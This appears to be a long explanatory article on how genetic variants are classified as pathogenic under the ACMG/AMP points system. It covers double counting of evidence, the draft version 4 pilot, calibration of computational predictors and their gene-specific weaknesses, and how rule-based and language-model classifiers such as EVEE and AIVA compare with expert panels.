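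Suppose the curator granted PP3 improperly, after trying programs until one predicted damage. The probability has risen by only nine percentage points, but the doctor may now treat the variant as the explanation for the seizures, and the parents may use it for testing in their next pregnancy. The same mistake on a variant with seven points would not change its class. A reviewer can find classifications that depend on a single criterion by removing each criterion in turn and seeing whether the class changes.

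Wrongly applying a stronger criterion can cause a larger error. If a curator mistakenly accepts a laboratory experiment as strong evidence, a variant with 2 points goes up to 6, and its probability of being pathogenic rises from 32% to 90%.

Correctly chosen criteria are sometimes added up incorrectly. Laner gives an example of a variant classified as "likely pathogenic" based on two criteria for pathogenicity and one against, which together come to 2 points, too few for that classification. A calculator prevents this mistake, but it can't detect a criterion that shouldn't have been applied.

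The probability that a variant is pathogenic also depends on the prior, which the point total does not show. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system* acknowledges that the system fixes the prior within a narrow range. If only one in a hundred variants of some kind were pathogenic, six points would give a probability of 45% instead of 90%, but the variant would still be classified as likely pathogenic. The prior could be this low when a laboratory searches many genes that have little to do with the patient's symptoms.

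The points system also corrects two inconsistencies in the 2015 list. The list classified a variant with two strong criteria as pathogenic, although these total 8 points, or a 97.5% probability of pathogenicity, which is below the 99% meant to define that class. It classified a variant with one very strong and one moderate criterion as only likely pathogenic, although these total 10 points, or 99.4%. Tavtigian and colleagues are more concerned about the first inconsistency, because overstating the evidence that a variant is pathogenic is more likely to cause serious clinical errors.

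Points also make conflicting evidence easier to handle. Under the 2015 rules, a variant with contradictory criteria was classified as uncertain, but Richards and colleagues didn't specify how strong the contradiction had to be. In the points system, the curator subtracts points for evidence against pathogenicity. Two strong criteria for pathogenicity and one supporting criterion against it leave 7 points, which corresponds to a 95% probability that the variant is pathogenic. If the opposing criterion is strong, 4 points remain and the variant is classified as uncertain.

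The choice of method changes the class of a small share of variants. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants already classified under the 2015 combinations, and 299 (4.5%) changed class. Among these, 43 pathogenic and 28 likely pathogenic variants became uncertain.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying odds is valid only if the items of evidence are independent, meaning that among pathogenic variants, and separately among benign ones, knowing one item does not make another more or less likely. Tavtigian and colleagues list this as the first assumption of their model. When the assumption fails, the curator should multiply the odds of the first item by the odds of the second *given that the first is already known*. If the second item only repeats the first, those odds are 1 and it should get no points.

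A single strong item gives odds of pathogenicity of 18.7 and a probability of 67.5%. If a curator credits the same information under a second strong criterion, the odds become 350 and the probability 97.5%. The apparent chance that the variant is harmless falls from about one in three to one in forty without any new evidence. The variant is now likely pathogenic under the points system, and would be pathogenic under the 2015 list. Near a threshold, a much smaller overlap can change the classification. For example, counting a supporting item twice can raise a variant from 5 points to 6, the threshold for likely pathogenic.

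Double counting is usually harder to spot than a paper entered twice, because the same evidence is credited under two criteria with different names. One of Laner's examples credits both PVS1, for a predicted loss of the gene's function, and PS3, for an experiment. Laner argues that the two can't both be applied in this case and that a version of PVS1 for RNA results should be used instead. At full strength, PVS1 and PS3 together would earn 12 points, while PVS1 alone would earn 8.

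Predictions can also overlap with criterion PM1, which gives credit to a variant in a part of the protein where harmful variants cluster, because a prediction program may already have taken that location into account. *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification*, a study of an inherited heart rhythm disorder, therefore limited PP3 and PM1 together to the weight of one strong criterion. Without the limit, a variant with 4 points from the program and 2 from its location would be classified as likely pathogenic before anyone had considered evidence from patients or experiments.

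*OtoVCE*, a 2026 system that adds evidence from a language model to the classification of hearing-loss variants, uses the same formula and the same assumption. Its developers argue that population frequencies, experiments and patient reports are largely distinct kinds of data, and that the limit on computational criteria contains any remaining correlation among predictors. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a limit on predictions does not prevent a child who appears in two papers from being counted twice. Somebody still has to read both papers to notice the overlap.

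### The draft of version 4

According to Laner, one stated goal of version 4 of the standard is to avoid double counting. ELLA's developers expected version 4 in 2024, but ClinGen's *v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* records the launch of a third pilot phase on 14 July 2026, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. ClinGen says the pilot calculator is based on a draft and is not for clinical use, so laboratories are presumably still classifying patients' variants under the 2015 rules and their later refinements.

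The draft replaces codes such as PS3 with descriptive names and point values, and curators use decision trees to choose the value. ACMG divides the evidence into two main types: observations of people, and "predictive and functional data", which range from computer predictions to experiments. It also separates data that implicate a variant from data that implicate only its location in the genome. A patient's distinctive symptoms may point firmly to one gene without showing which variant in that gene is responsible.

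The draft caps the points from related evidence to limit overlap. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a draft data format, includes an example from inherited hearing loss. Observations of patients with the variant count for 2.5 points and new mutations for 3, but the two together are capped at 5. Another 4 points for how specifically the evidence implicates the gene and 7 for functional data bring the total to 16, well into the pathogenic class.

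ELLA's notes describe other safeguards. A missense variant may also disrupt splicing, the cutting and joining of RNA before the cell makes the protein. The curator assesses both effects but counts only the one with the higher score. Under the draft, rarity alone no longer earns a point, although some other criteria require it. The four-year-old's variant would lose its point for being absent from gnomAD, so its total would fall from 6 points to 5 unless another item earned more.

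However, ceilings can exclude independent evidence, and they don't catch overlap that stays below the limit. They are also easy to implement incorrectly in software. In July 2026, ClinGen fixed the calculator's summary of predictive and functional data, which had been adding up the values from before the ceiling was applied.

### Likely pathogenic on predictions alone

In the pilot of the draft, one missense variant reached 8 points, enough for "likely pathogenic", on predictive data alone. All 25 curators who classified it gave it that class, though two disagreed with the result. Under the original 2015 rules, PP3, the criterion for computational predictions, was a supporting criterion worth one point.

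"Predictive data" covers more than a program's score. In ELLA's account of the draft, the curator first checks whether the variant affects the versions of the gene's product that matter for the disease. The curator then converts the score of a predictor chosen in advance into points, and compares the variant with others nearby whose class is already known. The 8 points may therefore include credit for known harmful variants nearby, which the 2015 rules counted under other criteria. Pejaver's *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification* describes software for converting scores into points.

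Known pathogenic variants near the one being classified are evidence, since a protein that fails when one amino acid changes may well fail when the next one does. But if earlier curators relied on the same predictor to classify those neighbours as pathogenic, its output is counted twice, once through the score and again through the neighbours. Capping a single variant's points would not reveal this double counting. A reviewer would have to open the neighbours' records and check that evidence from patients or experiments supports their classifications.

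Many classifications already depend on AI-based criteria. *The ten year evolution of Sherloc* describes a points system that one testing laboratory has used on 2.6 million variants. When the researchers removed those criteria from 615,341 recent classifications, 21% of the classifications changed.

### Grades of uncertainty

The draft's low, middle and high grades separate uncertain variants that are probably harmless from those that are probably the cause of the disease. A variant with 5 points is a good candidate for follow-up tests because it needs only one more supporting item to become likely pathogenic, while a variant with no points needs six supporting items.

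The Sherloc study gives some support for using scores in this way. A variant's score closely tracked the ratio of later upgrades to downgrades (r² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). It was less closely related to whether the class would change at all (r² = 0.49). Part of the first result follows from the scoring method, because a variant one point below a threshold needs less new evidence to cross it. The study mostly compared the system's classifications with its own later ones, not with an independent record of who became ill.

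A grade also doesn't show how the curator arrived at it. Zero points can mean that nobody has studied the variant, or that a strong experiment showing damage is cancelled by an equally strong one showing none. Both variants are graded "uncertain, low", but if the experiment showing no damage turns out to be flawed, the contested variant rises to 4 points and a 68% probability of being pathogenic.

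### How far trained people differ

The pilot is also a good measure of human disagreement because everyone worked from the same evidence. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked curators from experienced clinical laboratories to classify 30 variants, which received an average of 26 classifications each. The organisers supplied the clinical data, the disease mechanism and estimates of how common the disease is.

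On a three-level scale (either pathogenic class, uncertain, or either benign class), agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the 30 variants. The published votes add up to 799 classifications, of which 26, about 3%, fell on a different level from the expected one. On the usual five-class scale, about 8% differed from the expected class. Nobody put a variant in a benign class when the expected answer was pathogenic, or the reverse.

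The disagreement was uneven. Ten of the 26 departures concerned one in-frame deletion, a change that removes part of a protein but leaves the rest readable. The curator has to judge how much the missing part matters. The expected class was likely pathogenic, with 7 points. Sixteen curators agreed, but ten called the variant uncertain, a result that a clinic would set aside rather than act on. On another in-frame deletion, seven curators chose pathogenic, sixteen likely pathogenic and two uncertain.

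In an abstract on an earlier round of 20 variants, Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026) report why curators disagreed about an in-frame deletion of two exons, the segments of a gene that carry the code for its protein. Some curators took known harmful missense variants in the deleted stretch as a sign that it was critical, and others did not. They also disagreed about how much weight to give to patients with the deletion, given that it was more common in the population than a harmful variant should be. More careful arithmetic would not have removed these differences of judgement.

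The organisers also asked each curator whether they agreed with the class they had reached. On the deletion that split the group sixteen to ten, only about three of the 26 objected to their own result. Most people on both sides were content, so asking a reviewer whether a classification seems right would not have exposed the split. All 26 curators classified a missense variant with −1 point from predictive data alone as likely benign, as the draft instructed, but 11 disagreed with that class, so high agreement in the pilot partly measures how well people follow a decision tree.

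Everyday disagreement is probably greater than 3%, because curators normally have to find the papers themselves, and one may miss what another finds. However, the organisers chose variants to test particular parts of the draft, so the mix is not typical of a laboratory's usual work.

An AI program that gave the expected answer on 97% of these variants, on a three-level scale, would match the average trained curator. For the hardest deletion, though, one person's classification is a poor answer key. An AI argument that concluded "uncertain" would be wrong by the organisers' standard, but ten of 26 specialists would have reached the same conclusion.

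## What a predictor's score is worth as evidence

Under the 2015 rules, a variant effect predictor could add at most one point to a variant's total. Since 2022, ClinGen has allowed some programs to add up to four points, the same maximum as a laboratory experiment. It based the change on measurements of how often variants with a given score turn out to be pathogenic. Those measurements are reliable on average but much less so for particular genes.

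### How a program arrives at a score

Brandes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Genetics*, describes several ways to build a predictor. REVEL and PolyPhen learn from variants that people have labelled pathogenic or benign. SIFT and phyloP compare species, on the principle that a change is probably harmful if evolution has kept the position unchanged. ESM1b is a protein language model, trained on protein sequences to predict which amino acid, or building block, belongs at each position. It rates a variant as damaging when the new amino acid is improbable there. AlphaMissense combines this approach with protein structure and treats variants found in the general population as examples of harmless ones.

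These programs rank variants well. Given one pathogenic and one benign variant from ClinVar, a modern model ranks the pathogenic one as more damaging over 90% of the time for many types of variant, according to Brandes. But a curator can't tell from a ranking how many points to give. In ClinGen's calibration, for example, a REVEL score of 0.70 corresponds to a roughly 10% to 21% chance of disease, not 70%.

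### From a score to PP3 or BP4

The 2015 rules avoided this problem by giving every prediction the lowest weight. The Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration* attributes the limit to the relatively low sensitivity and specificity of the predictors available then. Curators also had to consult at least two programs, and all of them had to agree. Nobody had set a standard for which programs to use or how many, so laboratories applied the rule differently.

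In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) measured how a program's scores relate to pathogenicity instead of relying on agreement between programs. They tested 13 programs on 11,834 rare missense variants from 1,914 genes, all classified as pathogenic or benign in ClinVar. They first excluded variants in the programs' training data, where they could obtain it. For each possible score, they calculated what share of the known variants with similar scores was pathogenic.

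The researchers had to correct that share because ClinVar is not a random sample of human variation. They estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic and used this as the prior. They then set each threshold at the score where the corrected probability reached the level required for supporting, moderate or strong evidence, with a margin for sampling error.

With this prior, supporting evidence needs odds of 2.4 and brings the probability of pathogenicity to 10%. Moderate evidence needs odds of 5.8 (21%), strong evidence 33.5 (61%) and very strong evidence 1,124 (98%). The points system requires lower odds, such as 18.7 for strong evidence, because it starts from a prior of 10%. Requiring higher odds gives curators some protection against overstated scores.

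Developers don't always use the same standard for "strong" evidence. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* calibrated a newer model with the 10% prior, so its "strong" means odds of about 18.7. ClinGen's thresholds are based on a different requirement, so curators can't compare the two sets directly.

Four of the original 13 programs (REVEL, BayesDel, MutPred2 and VEST4) reached strong evidence for pathogenicity. In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY_R, a version of VARITY trained only on rare variants. The table gives their thresholds. For ESM1b, unlike the others, a lower score means more damage.

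| Points | REVEL | AlphaMissense | ESM1b | VARITY_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 (strong) | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more | −24.0 or less | 0.965 or more |
| +3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 | 0.915 to 0.964 |
| +2 (moderate) | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 | 0.842 to 0.914 |
| +1 (supporting) | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 | 0.675 to 0.841 |
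| 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 | 0.252 to 0.674 |
| −1 (supporting) | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 | 0.117 to 0.251 |
| −2 (moderate) | 0.053 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 | 0.064 to 0.116 |
| −3 | 0.017 to 0.052 | 0.070 or less | 8.8 or more | 0.037 to 0.063 |
| −4 (strong) | 0.016 or less | not reached | not reached | 0.036 or less |

The three-point rows were included in anticipation of version 4, since the 2015 rules have no strength between moderate and strong. ClinGen's 2022 recommendations also stop at −2 for benign evidence, although some programs reached lower values.

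AlphaMissense's developers label a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores at least 0.564, but scores between 0.564 and 0.791 earn no points. The cut-off that ESM1b's developers recommend, −7.5, also falls in the range that earns no points. AlphaMissense's "likely pathogenic" label may therefore provide no support for PP3, which a reviewer can check by looking up the variant's score.

Bergquist and colleagues checked the thresholds on ClinVar variants added after the calibration set. The evidence was generally at least as strong as each row requires, although some of the older programs fell short in the three-point rows. The new programs were at best modestly better than the old ones. The researchers also tried EVE, a model trained on families of related proteins, but did not recommend it because it had no score for about half of the benign variants.

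For the four-year-old with seizures, the change can decide the class. Suppose the curator lowers the evidence from the new mutation (PS2) to moderate because the symptoms fit the gene too loosely. The variant then gets 2 points for the mutation, 1 for rarity and 1 for an ordinary prediction, so the total is 4 and the variant is uncertain. If its REVEL score is 0.95, the prediction earns 4 points instead of 1, and the total of 7 makes the variant likely pathogenic even though the symptoms fit the gene no better.

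*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* counted the rare missense variants with strong PP3 evidence in the genomes of 300 research participants with rare diseases. The median was one per person, and nobody had more than four. That is a manageable number, though some geneticists had worried that the new thresholds would produce too much strong evidence. It also means that a typical patient has a variant with a very high score whether or not it explains the illness. Some of these variants probably cause disease only in people with two altered copies of the gene.

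### Tests that reuse the training data

Testing a predictor on variants from its training data inflates its score. Removing those variants from the test solves only part of the problem, because the predictor can also learn which genes tend to have pathogenic labels. It can then score a new variant correctly without having learned anything about that variant.

Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) measured how well a program performs using this in *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*. They tested 60 predictors on 10,456 variants that were added to two disease databases only after October 2021. They also built a deliberately crude model that gave every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's earlier variants labelled pathogenic.

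The researchers compared the models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen pathogenic variant scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The crude model reached 0.74, although it could not distinguish between variants in the same gene. AlphaMissense and VARITY_R reached 0.88.

When Rastogi and colleagues used equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants from each gene, many predictors did worse, especially those that combine other programs' scores. Programs not trained on disease labels, such as AlphaMissense and ESM1b, did not. Some of the lost accuracy may have been legitimate, because genes differ in how well they tolerate change. But a reviewer can't determine whether a particular variant is harmful just from knowing that its gene is linked to disease.

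Programs that use population frequency have a similar weakness. The version of BayesDel with frequency data did about 4% better overall than the version without it, but was worse at telling pathogenic variants from the rarest benign ones, which are the hard cases in rare disease. Its score also overlaps with the frequency criteria, which is partly why Bergquist and colleagues left such programs out of their calibration.

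Overlap in the labels is the hardest kind to remove. If a laboratory used REVEL to classify a variant as pathogenic, that variant will appear to confirm REVEL in later tests. This mattered little when a prediction counted for one point, but it matters more now that a prediction can count for four. Rastogi and colleagues want databases to record the evidence behind each classification so that future tests can exclude these cases.

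ClinGen's expert panels already keep such records. Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) used them in *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* to find variants that could be classified from the panels' other evidence alone. In 16 genes with enough of these variants, the points from REVEL, calibrated separately for each gene, agreed with the classification 83% to 100% of the time. This is better evidence than a high AUROC on ClinVar as a whole, though it covers only well-studied genes.

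### Thresholds that are right only on average

Pejaver and colleagues pooled variants from all disease genes because most genes have too few known variants to calibrate separately. A pooled threshold can be correct overall but overstate the evidence in one gene and understate it in another.

*Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (Tejura and colleagues, 2024) examined REVEL and BayesDel in 3,668 genes. The researchers grouped each gene's variants into ClinGen's score ranges and counted the wrong predictions in each. Only about 10% of the ranges contained enough known variants to analyse. Of those, about 70% had more errors than ClinGen's recommendations allow. About 22% of the uncertain missense variants in these genes had scores in such a range, including 100,629 variants for REVEL.

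Genes also have different priors. Chen and colleagues estimated the share of rare missense variants that are pathogenic in each of 648 genes, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to 32%, with a median of 5%. Suppose a score has odds of 33.5, enough for strong evidence. The curator awards four points whatever the gene, but the formula gives a probability of 25% in a gene where 1% of such variants are pathogenic and 89% in a gene where 20% are.

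Gene-specific thresholds can make a large difference. In *MSH2*, one of the genes behind Lynch syndrome, REVEL's genome-wide thresholds gave evidence in the correct direction for 53% of variants of known class. Thresholds made for *MSH2* raised this to 93%. Earlier gains from gene-specific thresholds were smaller. *GAVIN*, an older method based on the predictor CADD, raised median accuracy from 84.5% to 87.5% in the genes where CADD worked best.

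Chen and colleagues had enough known variants to calibrate at least one predictor separately in only 132 genes, about 3% of disease genes, though these account for 8.3% of registered genetic tests. For 2,637 other genes, they pooled variants from protein domains (the distinct structural parts of a protein) with similar patterns of scores. In *COL12A1*, for example, variants in the collagen domains tend to score high and those in the fibronectin domains low, so one set of thresholds doesn't suit the whole protein.

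Pooling by domain is a compromise. With REVEL, it gave benign evidence to more benign variants, but the share of pathogenic variants that received four points fell by 26.7 percentage points. The genome-wide thresholds may have been too lenient, or the domain thresholds may be too strict. The check against expert panels doesn't settle which, because domain thresholds were more accurate than genome-wide ones in only 7 of 14 genes.

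Expert panels are adding the genome-wide thresholds to their own rules, according to *REVELations Uncovering Hidden Heterogeneity Lurking in the Generalized Calibration*. ClinGen permits gene-specific calibration when a panel considers it more appropriate. A reviewer who sees four points for a prediction should therefore ask whether anyone has checked the threshold in that gene, and treat the points cautiously if nobody has.

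### Accuracy from mixing different kinds of variant

Newer models also score variants outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and their published accuracy can be very high. Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) found in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions* that these results are inflated because pathogenic variants are more common in some parts of the genome than in others.

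In *學習全基因體定序分析與臨床應用*, a Chinese-language account of a year spent on this research, Po-Yu Lin (2025) explains how Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from many species, can appear more accurate than it is. Most known variants at splice sites are pathogenic, while most of those in the 5′ untranslated region, a stretch at the start of the RNA that doesn't code for protein, are benign. Evo 2 rates nearly all the splice variants as damaging and nearly all the others as harmless, so it appears accurate when researchers combine the two groups, even though it separates pathogenic from benign variants poorly within each group.

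A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. In it, 90 of 100 splice variants are pathogenic, as are 10 of 100 variants from the untranslated region. A program scores every splice variant 1 and every other variant 0. Within each group, its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

If we combine the groups and draw one pathogenic and one benign variant at random, the chance that the pathogenic one is a splice variant and the benign one is not is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In another 18% of draws the scores tie, and ties count as half. A program that scores variants only by their region, which the curator already knows, therefore has an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90.

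Comparisons between ancestry groups can mislead in a similar way. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* notes that databases contain many more people of European ancestry, and so more of the very rare variants found in that group. Those variants are more often harmful and easier to predict. A predictor can look better for Europeans partly because their data contain a different mix of variants, so a fair comparison has to match variants by frequency.

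Uneven mutation rates across the genome can also bias predictors' scores, according to research described in AZoLifeSciences' *Genetic Prediction Tools May Misjudge Mutation Risks, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers could not say how much this affects any one patient's result.

### Why several predictors count once

A curator may feel much surer when six programs all predict damage than when only one does, but PP3 still counts once because the programs share data. Some also use other programs' scores as inputs. REVEL uses FATHMM's, for example, so when the two agree, part of that agreement comes from counting FATHMM's score twice.

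Results from *P-KNN*, Lin's method for calibrating several predictors together, indicate how much the predictors overlap. For a new variant, the method finds the known variants with the most similar scores across all the predictors and calculates what share of them is pathogenic. The researchers measured evidence as the logarithm of the odds, which adds up like points. For pathogenic variants, BayesDel, the best single predictor, averaged 2.24. Two independent predictors of that quality would total 4.48, but all 13 together reached only 2.56. The method may lose some strong evidence because it relies on a limited number of similar variants, but most of the shortfall is probably due to predictors repeating the same evidence.

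Combining programs properly therefore adds some evidence, but much less than counting their votes suggests. The gain was larger for benign variants, from 1.56 to 2.29. *P-KNN* also found that adding up predictions and experimental results as the guidelines prescribe consistently overstated pathogenicity, so predictions overlap with experimental results as well as with each other.

Choosing a program after seeing the scores causes a different error. Suppose each of five programs wrongly gives strong evidence of pathogenicity for 2% of benign variants, and their errors are independent. A curator who always picks the highest score would then make this error for 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, of benign variants. Real programs share errors, so the true increase would be smaller, but the published thresholds would still not apply. ClinGen therefore requires laboratories to choose one program in advance,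 either for all genes or for each gene.

AI systems that read many scores make this rule harder to follow. *RareCollab* (2026), a diagnostic system built on a language model, uses the model to assess whether a dozen measures, including REVEL, FATHMM, CADD, SIFT and PolyPhen-2, together support pathogenicity. A separate part of the system judges the variant's ClinVar record. Keeping predictions in one component is sensible, but the ClinVar classification may also have relied on REVEL. A reviewer should count the predictions once and check what evidence the ClinVar submitters used.

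The four-point limit on PP3 serves partly to contain this overlap. It also reflects the programs' performance, since none reached very strong evidence for pathogenicity. The limit also keeps any single prediction below the six points needed for "likely pathogenic", so a curator needs other evidence to reach that classification. The draft of version 4 weakens this last protection, because its broader category of predictive data can reach eight points.

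### The case for giving predictions more weight

Brandes argues that it may be time for new guidelines that give predictions a more central role. The argument is strongest for the rarest variants. About 90% of missense variants in ClinVar are uncertain, and many will never be found in enough patients for a comparison or be tested in a laboratory. A predictor can score all of them immediately, and its error rate can be measured, unlike that of a curator's opinion of a single case report.

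Bergquist and colleagues argue that critics often set an unfair standard by objecting that no program is reliable enough to make a diagnosis alone, since almost no other type of evidence can do so either. For some variants, they consider predictions comparable to laboratory experiments.

Chen and colleagues provide some direct support. They took 787 variants that expert panels had classified in 23 genes and replaced the panels' predictive evidence with REVEL points calibrated for each gene. The number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, and no variant moved between pathogenic and benign classes. However, the study doesn't show that the 32 newly classified variants are in the right class, which would take later evidence from patients or experiments.

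Better thresholds can't fix every error. Most predictors are designed to detect loss of function, and Brandes notes that they do worse on variants that make a protein overactive or cause it to interfere with the normal copy. In a gene where such variants cause disease, a low score is therefore weak evidence that a variant is benign. And if predictions settle more classifications, fewer variants will have independent labels for testing new predictors.

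On this evidence, a predictor's score can reasonably count for four points in genes where its thresholds have passed a test on independently classified variants. The case for giving it more than four points, or for giving it four in a gene where nobody has tested the thresholds, is much weaker.

### New models and scores with explanations

Newer models need their own calibration before their scores can count as evidence. Neither Bergquist and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues calibrated Evo 2, popEVE (a successor to EVE that adds human population data) or AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that predicts effects on gene activity and splicing. AlphaGenome's outputs also describe thousands of molecular features instead of disease, so it may correctly predict a change in splicing that is harmless.

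A newer model isn't necessarily better for a given variant. Curtis (2025), in *Assessment of ability of a DNA language model to predict pathogenicity*, compared GPN-MSA, a DNA language model, with 45 other predictors on rare coding variants in 18 pairs of genes and traits. GPN-MSA was not the best predictor for any gene. Curtis suggests it may still be useful outside coding regions, where there are fewer alternatives.

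Some systems now explain their scores in words. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes EVEE, which the interpretability company built with the Mayo Clinic. EVEE works in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads Evo 2's internal representation of the DNA with and without the variant, and estimates whether the variant is pathogenic.
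2. Other classifiers estimate which known features the variant disrupts, such as a splice site or a protein domain.
3. A language model receives these estimates, together with information about the variant and the gene, and writes an explanation.

Goodfire reports an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 ClinVar variants. That figure combines many types of variant, so it may be inflated in the way Lu and colleagues describe. Goodfire's other findings are more informative: EVEE outperformed other methods within different types of variant, and its performance carried over to laboratory data on four genes. But even a high AUROC doesn't establish how many points a score should receive.

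The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Goodfire had a language model grade them for 154 variants with well-established classifications. They averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from only basic information about the variant. No geneticist graded the explanations, and well-studied variants are the most likely to appear in a language model's training data. People would want explanations for the roughly two million uncertain variants in EVEE, where it is hardest to tell whether an explanation is right.

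An explanation of this kind should add no points beyond those given for the score, because both come from the same model. It may make a wrong score more persuasive, since the language model is given the pathogenicity estimate before it writes the explanation. Goodfire itself says experts should treat the explanations as hypotheses. They can still be useful if they lead to a test. If EVEE predicts that a variant disrupts splicing, the laboratory can analyse the patient's RNA, and the result would be new evidence.

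## Where a language model's argument enters the rules

A language model's argument that cites patients, experiments and population data is harder to fit into the rules than an explanation written from a predictor's score. Suppose the four-year-old's variant has 5 points, 4 for the new mutation and 1 for rarity, and needs one more to be classed as likely pathogenic. If a language model writes a page of reasoning that concludes "likely pathogenic", the curator has to decide whether that conclusion can count as the missing point.

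### Why a reputable source no longer earns points

The 2015 rules allowed something similar, because PP5 and BP6 gave a supporting point for a reputable source's classification. *The ACMG/AMP reputable source criteria for the interpretation of sequence variants* (Biesecker and Harrison, 2018), written with ClinGen's working group on variant interpretation, ended both criteria.

According to *Clinical implications and considerations for evaluation of in silico algorithms*, a critical tenet of the rules is that a classification depends on scientific evidence, weighted by its type. A classification summarises observations without adding a new one. If one laboratory calls a variant pathogenic because of a single experiment, a second laboratory that gives points to both the experiment and that conclusion counts the experiment twice. The second laboratory can't tell that it has done so unless it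 can see the first laboratory's reasons. Conclusions can also outlast their evidence, as the old database entry did in the long QT family.

Some software still gives points for another source's conclusion. VarSome, a widely used classification program, applies PP5 and BP6 and gives very strong weight to a ClinVar entry from an expert panel. That is worth 8 points, enough for "likely pathogenic" with no other evidence. VarSome's developers switch this source off when they calibrate the program, but they keep it on in normal use because the remaining evidence is often not enough and they don't want users to miss a variant that somebody has reported as pathogenic. This is a good reason to show the curator the panel's entry. A laboratory could even adopt the panel's class outright, since a panel has usually examined the variant more closely than a program can. But it is a mistake to add points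 for the panel's conclusion to points for the same underlying evidence.

Other programs also reuse an existing classification as evidence, but less visibly. Costa, García and colleagues (2025) found in *The promises and pitfalls of automated variant interpretation* that a program called TAPES awards PS3, the criterion for laboratory experiments, when ClinVar lists a variant as pathogenic with three or four stars. The stars show how well an entry has been reviewed. PathoMAN, a program for cancer genes, awards PS3 with only two stars. A curator who sees PS3 in the output would expect an experiment behind it.

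### Rule-based programs as a baseline

Developers of language-model systems usually compare them with these older programs, which apply coded versions of the criteria to databases. Costa and colleagues ran four of the older programs on 256 variants that expert panels had classified for heart muscle disease, hereditary cancer and inherited diabetes. In the table, "pathogenic" includes "likely pathogenic".

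| Program | Agreement with the panels on three levels | Pathogenic variants called pathogenic | Uncertain variants called pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneBe | 82.1% | 100% | 55.0% |
| VarSome | 81.9% | 98.2% | 56.7% |
| Franklin | 78.4% | 100% | 50.0% |
| InterVar | 59.3% | 57.7% | 34.0% |

Three of the programs classified almost all pathogenic variants correctly but raised at least half of the uncertain ones to a pathogenic class. A program that counts ClinVar entries as evidence would produce this pattern, because ClinVar includes the panels' conclusions. A pathogenic entry adds points, but an uncertain entry adds none, so the program relies on other evidence. VarSome is designed to work this way. Costa and colleagues did not test this explanation, and clearly pathogenic variants are easier to classify anyway. But the high scores come from variants whose class anyone can look up, and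 laboratories most need help with variants whose class they cannot look up.

*Automating ACMG variant classifications with BIAS-2015 v2.1.1* (Eisenhart, Brickey and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer program that found 74.0% of the pathogenic variants among 8,703 from expert panels, compared with 64.3% for InterVar. The comparison favors BIAS-2015 because its developers tuned its thresholds on the same variants. The program also treats an expert panel's ClinVar entry as sufficient on its own for "pathogenic". The developers acknowledge the risk of circularity but point out that the criteria PP5 and BP6 applied to only 2,000 to 3,000 of the test variants, which is still between a quarter and a third of them. The panels never used either criterion on these variants.

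BIAS-2015 leaves nine of the 28 criteria to the user, mostly those that need information about the patient or family. For the four-year-old, it could not count the new mutation as evidence unless somebody entered it. It does apply PS3, but it sets the strength by how many papers a text-mining database links to the variant, not by what any experiment found. A system that can read the papers should be able to judge the strength better.

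### When the model names the class

Tarun Mamidi developed AIVA, a language-model system that performs variant analysis from start to finish. DiPalma and Mamidi (2025), in *End-to-End AI-Enabled Variant Analysis in Seqera Studios*, describe it as a platform that users question in ordinary language. For each variant in the classification test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the gene, the disease and the inheritance pattern. It returned a class, a confidence level, the criteria it had applied and a summary of the evidence.

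The test covered 8,387 variants from 35 expert panels. AIVA reached a macro F1 of 80.5%, against 75.3% for BIAS-2015 and 60.6% for InterVar. Macro F1 penalises both missed variants and false calls at each of the three levels, then averages the levels. The counts behind the score are more useful to a reviewer:

| Panel's class | AIVA: pathogenic | AIVA: uncertain | AIVA: benign |
|---|---|---|---|
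| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic (3,518) | 3,113 | 404 | 1 |
| Uncertain (2,851) | 464 | 2,250 | 137 |
| Benign or likely benign (2,018) | 18 | 540 | 1,460 |

AIVA's classifications differed from the panels' on 1,564 variants, or 19%. The developers report that fewer than 1.3% of these errors were reversals between pathogenic and benign. There were 19 reversals, or 0.2% of all variants.

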